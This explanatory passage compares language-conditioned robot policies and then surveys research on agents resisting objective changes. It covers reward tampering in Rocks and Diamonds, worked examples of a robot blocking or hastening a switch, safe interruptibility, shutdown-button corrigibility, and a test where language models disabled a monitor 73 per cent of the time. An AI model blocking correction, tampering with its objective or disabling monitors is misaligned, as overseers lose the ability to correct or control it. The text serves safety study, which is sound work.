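The scores so far can't be used to rank the three routes. METATRON reached 83 per cent of its targets and RLZero won 83 per cent of its comparisons, but the first figure measures distance to a point, while the second measures a language model's preference between two videos. In METATRON's tests, every system received numbers rather than sentences, so the tests don't show how well a language model chooses those numbers.

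RLZero's test is a fairer comparison because every method received the same phrases and log. It suggests that imitating generated pictures works better than rewarding an agent for resembling a phrase. However, the other methods also had to learn a new policy for each phrase, so the difference may not come only from how they interpreted the language. Neither study included a vision-language-action model or had people write rewards for the same requests. A direct comparison would give one robot the same instructions by all three routes and count how often it did what the person meant.

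### What a person can check before the robot moves

When a program translates text into numeric goals for a robot's policy, those numbers record how the request was interpreted. This record helps locate the error if, for example, an operator asks for a cup to be put on the left shelf and the robot puts it on the right one. If the log shows a hand target on the right shelf, the language model or its program translated the request incorrectly. If the target was on the left, the policy failed to follow it. A policy that maps words directly to joint commands leaves no such record unless its designers add one.

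When goals are expressed as numbers, a program can also reject any hand target outside a permitted area or cap the walking speed, whatever the language model wrote. METATRON's programs already contain some limits of this kind, such as a minimum distance between the feet.

But limiting the target does not limit how the robot moves. METATRON's average error is 6 cm, so a target 5 cm from a glass can be unsafe even if it is in a permitted area. A harmless-looking target can also have surprising results. When Tessler and colleagues suddenly requested 2 metres per second from a standing robot, it often did a front roll. A velocity doesn't specify how the body should move, and a roll was presumably one of the movements the policy had learned that matched the request. They now raise the requested speed gradually, which an operator can do in code without retraining.

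How much an operator can learn from an input before the robot moves depends on its form:

| Input | What a person can read in it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Target for a wrist | Where the hand should be, and when | The path and the rest of the body |
| Requested return | How much reward to collect | How to collect it |
| Reward weights | What counts, and how much | How often each event will happen |
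| Sentence | The person's wording | How the robot will interpret it |
| Task vector | Almost nothing directly | – |

The entries of a task vector have no fixed meaning. In the earlier warehouse example, (0, 1/3) meant "go to the shelf" only because B gave the dock and the shelf one entry each. If every vector in the model were rotated by 45 degrees, the same task would become (−0.24, 0.24), but the policy would behave exactly as before because the inner products would be unchanged. Limiting a vector's length can't separate one task from another either, since every BFM-Zero task vector has a length of 16, whether it stands for a wave or a leap.

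Li and colleagues nevertheless describe BFM-Zero's representation as explainable. A program can recover part of a vector's meaning by calculating z·B(s), the reward that the vector implies for a state s, and listing the states that score highest. For the robot that should have gone to the wet dock, the list would have had the dry aisle at the top, exposing the kind of least-squares error that Tu and colleagues address. The list doesn't show how the robot will move to reach those states, so the operator would still need to run the policy in a simulator first.

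## Whether an agent would interfere with its own objective setting

An operator can change an adjustable agent's objective only if the new setting reaches the policy. In the experiments so far, the agent had no way to block the setting. A robot working in the same building as its operator and control panel could in principle avoid the operator or unplug the panel. Whether it would gain by doing so depends on how its training counts rewards received after the objective changes.

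### Rocks and Diamonds

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies this question in a gridworld called Rocks and Diamonds. The agent pushes objects by walking into them, and at every step it earns points for the objects in a goal area. One number sets how many points a rock is worth and another sets how many a diamond is worth, and each is either 1 or −1. The designers want diamonds, but the initial setting rewards rocks. If the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects both numbers. The agent can also flip either number by stepping on a square that controls it.

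The researchers work out what an ideal agent of each of five designs would do:

| Design | How it judges a plan | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | By the rewards it will receive, whatever the setting is by then | Sets both numbers to 1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| TI-considering | By the current setting, allowing for how a new setting would change its later actions | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
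| TI-ignoring | By the current setting, as if it would always follow that setting | Lets the user correct it and collects diamonds |
| Direct learning | By what the user really wants, inferred from the user's corrections | Goes straight to the user, then collects diamonds |
| Counterfactual | By the setting that would have resulted from a fixed, safe policy | Predicts that the user would have chosen diamonds, and collects them |

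Time-inconsistency (TI) occurs when a change of objective makes an agent undo its earlier work. With one rock and one diamond in the goal area, the standard agent earns 2 points per step, although the designers' intended reward would be 0.

These results come from reasoning about ideal planners, not from training runs, and they depend on assumptions. The result for the TI-ignoring agent assumes that the setting affects the world only through the agent's own actions. If other people could see the setting, an agent might change it to persuade them that it will cooperate. The direct-learning agent has a reason to learn more about what the user wants, and Everitt and colleagues warn that it might interrogate the user by force.

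### Ten steps and one switch

A small example shows where these incentives come from. An episode lasts ten steps, and a robot pursuing objective A earns a reward of 1 per step. After five steps, the operator switches the robot to objective B, and from then on it does nothing that A rewards. The robot can block the switch, but doing so takes one step, which earns no reward.

If only rewards under A count, blocking the switch is worth 9 and allowing it is worth 5, so the robot blocks it. The robot would also block if it were unsure the switch was coming, as long as it put the probability above one in five. If each reward counts under whichever objective is in force at the time, and B also gives a reward of 1 per step, allowing the switch is worth 10, so the robot allows it.

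That second result depends on the two objectives giving about the same reward per step. Suppose B gives 2 per step, and the robot can spend its first step bringing the switch forward. Waiting yields 5 + 10 = 15, and bringing the switch forward yields 9 × 2 = 18. If B gives only 0.5 per step, waiting yields 7.5 and the robot does better to block the switch. It leaves the switch alone only if B gives between 0.8 and 1.25 per step, and the less reward it loses by interfering, the narrower this range becomes.

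In practice, different settings seldom give an agent the same return. In GIGAFLOW, for example, lowering the red-light penalty never reduces the return for a given way of driving and often increases it. An agent that counted rewards under whichever setting was in force would therefore tend to gain from a switch to a lower penalty and lose from a switch to a higher one.

### What training teaches about switches

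Many adjustable agents train with one setting per episode. The robot arm kept its target until the episode ended, and Sony's game agents kept their style weights for a whole fight. No action in such training leads to a change of setting, so the agent can't learn that some actions prevent a change or bring it on sooner. It estimates value as if the present setting will last. In the ten-step example, it would estimate 10 for carrying on and 9 for blocking, so it would carry on.

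This resembles the TI-ignoring design, but the agent hasn't learned to respect the switch. It may still knock over the control panel on its way to a parcel. The agent can obey a new setting without having practised switches, as Sony's agents did, because the situation after a switch resembles one in which it had that setting from the start.

Training with switches in mid-episode could teach the agent more, and what it learns would depend on how the designers count the return. The table gives the value of each choice in the ten-step example when B pays 2:

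| Rewards counted | Leave the switch alone | Block it | Bring it forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, under the objective in force | 15 | 9 | **18** |
| All, under A | 5 | **9** | 0 |
| Only those before the switch | 5 | **9** | 0 |
| Those before the switch, plus an estimate of what A would have paid afterwards | **10** | 9 | 9 |

Treating a switch as the end of an episode and counting only the rewards before it teaches the agent to block the switch. With a reward like the robot arm's, which is −1 for every step short of the target, the same rule could instead teach the agent to hasten the switch, because ending the episode early avoids further penalties.

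The learning algorithm can determine whether an agent would interfere with its objective setting, even if nobody intended it to. FB's training loss uses the same task vector for the current and next states, even if the operator changed the vector between them. FB therefore estimates what would happen if the current objective lasted, as in the table's last row. PPO, which trained GIGAFLOW's drivers, learns from the rewards the agent actually received, so switching objectives mid-episode would put it in the first row unless the designers changed the calculation.

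### Interruptions during learning

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) analyses a simpler kind of intervention, in which an operator temporarily overrides the agent's actions. In its example, a robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, the operator shuts it down and carries it in. This lowers the average reward for going out to 0.5, so the robot may learn to stay indoors, although the operator never meant to discourage it from going out.

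Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if its policy still approaches the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, has this property because it updates its estimates using the best action in the next state, whatever the agent did there. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, uses the action the agent took, including any action the operator forced on it, so interruptions affect its estimates. Orseau and Armstrong make Sarsa safely interruptible by instead using an action that the agent's own policy would have chosen.

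The proofs for these two algorithms assume a finite world in which the agent can get from any state to any other and tries every action infinitely often. To explore enough, the agent must at first ignore some of the operator's interruptions, and the share it obeys approaches 100 per cent only in the limit. This might be unacceptable to an operator who needs an emergency button. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether policy-search methods, which include PPO, can easily be made safe in this sense.

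An agent that plans as if its present objective will last has no reason to prepare for an interruption, even one the operator has announced. For example, a robot due for a new objective at 2 a.m. should put its parcel down first. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

### Making the agent indifferent

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, classes this problem as one part of corrigibility, the broader aim of building agents that let their makers correct them. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, study it through an agent with a shutdown button. They want the agent to meet five requirements:

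- It shuts down when someone presses the button.
- It has no incentive to prevent the press.
- It has no incentive to cause the press.
- Any machines or programs it builds also obey the button.
- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

It has been proved that an agent will give up some reward to prevent the button press if the reward for shutting down is too low, and to cause the press if that reward is too high. The ten-step robot prevents the press when the reward for B is below 0.8 and causes it when the reward is above 1.25, giving up some reward in both cases.

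One remedy is to compensate the agent so that it expects the same total reward whether or not the press occurs. When the ten-step robot's objective switches, the program would add the reward A would still have given and subtract the reward B is expected to give. With B at 2 per step, waiting then yields 5 + 10 + (5 − 10) = 10. Bringing the switch forward yields 18 + (9 − 18) = 9, so the robot no longer gains by interfering.

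Soares and colleagues show that this remedy fails in two other ways. The agent won't give up anything, however small, to make the machines it builds obey the button, because the compensation cancels whatever it would lose if they disobeyed. It can also gain by arranging for the button to be pressed when it has bad luck. Suppose it earns 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so that it earns 5 on average by just watching. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads. The compensation is based on what the agent earns when the button is not pressed, so the agent now gets 10 on tails as well. Soares and colleagues concluded that no known proposal met all five requirements.

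Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, claims to meet four of the five and offers an extension for the machines an agent builds. The method works as follows:

1. The agent gains the option of refusing any update at no cost, so it has no reason to spend effort on preventing one.
2. A network predicts how well each action would serve the original goal if the agent refused all updates.
3. The agent receives that prediction as an immediate reward, whether or not it refuses, plus a small bonus for accepting.
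4. The agent chooses the action with the highest immediate reward and gives no weight to later ones.

The ten-step robot would earn 10 by carrying on and 9 by blocking the switch. It would also get the bonus for accepting the switch, so it would carry on and accept. Hudson proves that the method doesn't reduce performance before an update arrives, provided that the world responds to the agent's actions and not to its goal. The method also requires that interfering lose the agent at least a little reward, because it gives the agent no reason to avoid blocking updates when doing so loses nothing.

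Hudson tested the method in two gridworlds. In the first, the agent had to cross squares that could send authorized or unauthorized shutdown signals, and it could press buttons to disable either kind. It was meant to disable only the unauthorized signals, and agents trained with the new method usually did this. Ordinary agents, agents with an extra reward for updates and agents forced to accept authorized updates almost never did. In the second world, picking certain unripe fruit triggered an update to a policy that picks only ripe fruit. The new method again came closest to the intended behaviour, but a large reward for updates did about as well. In a separate test, language models that could disable a monitor did so 73 per cent of the time when told to pursue the original goal and 1 per cent when told to pursue the transformed one.

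### Whether most objectives favour keeping options open

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, ask what agents do across many objectives. They call a decision procedure retargetable if changing its parameters can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. In their example from the video game Pac-Man, going left leads to death by a ghost and going right leads to a cherry or an apple. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. Death has the highest value in two of them and a fruit in the other four, so most settings make the agent stay alive.

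The argument applies even to agents that aren't optimal, as long as rearranging the values in each setting that leads to death gives others that lead to survival. Turner and Tadepalli regard staying alive as a way of seeking power because it keeps more outcomes available. They suggest that more capable training methods will be more retargetable, and may therefore eventually produce agents that seek power over people.

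An adjustable policy is retargetable by design, since the operator's input serves as the parameters. For most inputs, a capable warehouse robot might therefore avoid a stairwell it can't climb out of. But the theorem gives rearranged settings equal weight, while operators' requests may cluster on a few tasks. It also compares outcomes under only one setting at a time. Changing the setting leaves the dock and the shelf equally reachable, so the theorem doesn't by itself imply that the robot would resist the change. Whether it would resist depends on how it counts rewards after the switch.

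Philosophers have questioned the wider conclusion. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that the leading theorems of this kind face five challenges. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines earlier results by Turner and colleagues on optimal agents, and objects that keeping one's options open is very different from taking resources from others. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends the claim that agents tend to seek power, but finds that this tendency often predicts little, because in many situations no option clearly gives more power than another. The tendency should predict more for agents that could gain near-absolute power, which a warehouse robot could not do.

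### An experiment nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to have tested whether an objective-conditioned agent would learn to block or hasten a change to its own input. Hudson's gridworld experiments come closest, but each agent trained on one fixed goal, and the update in the fruit world replaced the whole policy. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) cites evidence that leading AI models can tamper with their rewards in weak ways, in scenarios researchers set up for the purpose. That evidence is about the reward mechanism rather than an objective input.

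Some adjustable agents already influence the input that sets their objective, as a side effect of how they act. OpTI-BFM infers its task vector from the rewards it finds, so where it goes affects what it pursues next. With METATRON, a program replaces the robot's goals whenever its torso drops too low. The policy finished training before anyone added that program, so it could not have learned to fall in order to get different goals. If someone continued its training with the program running, and getting up brought more reward than walking, the policy might learn to fall.

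A direct test could train a goal-conditioned arm beside two identical-looking levers, one that freezes the target and one that does nothing. If the arm pulled the working lever more often than the dummy, and mainly before unfavourable switches, the pulls would probably not be accidental. Repeating the training with each way of counting the return would show whether the incentives in the ten-step example carry over to a trained network.
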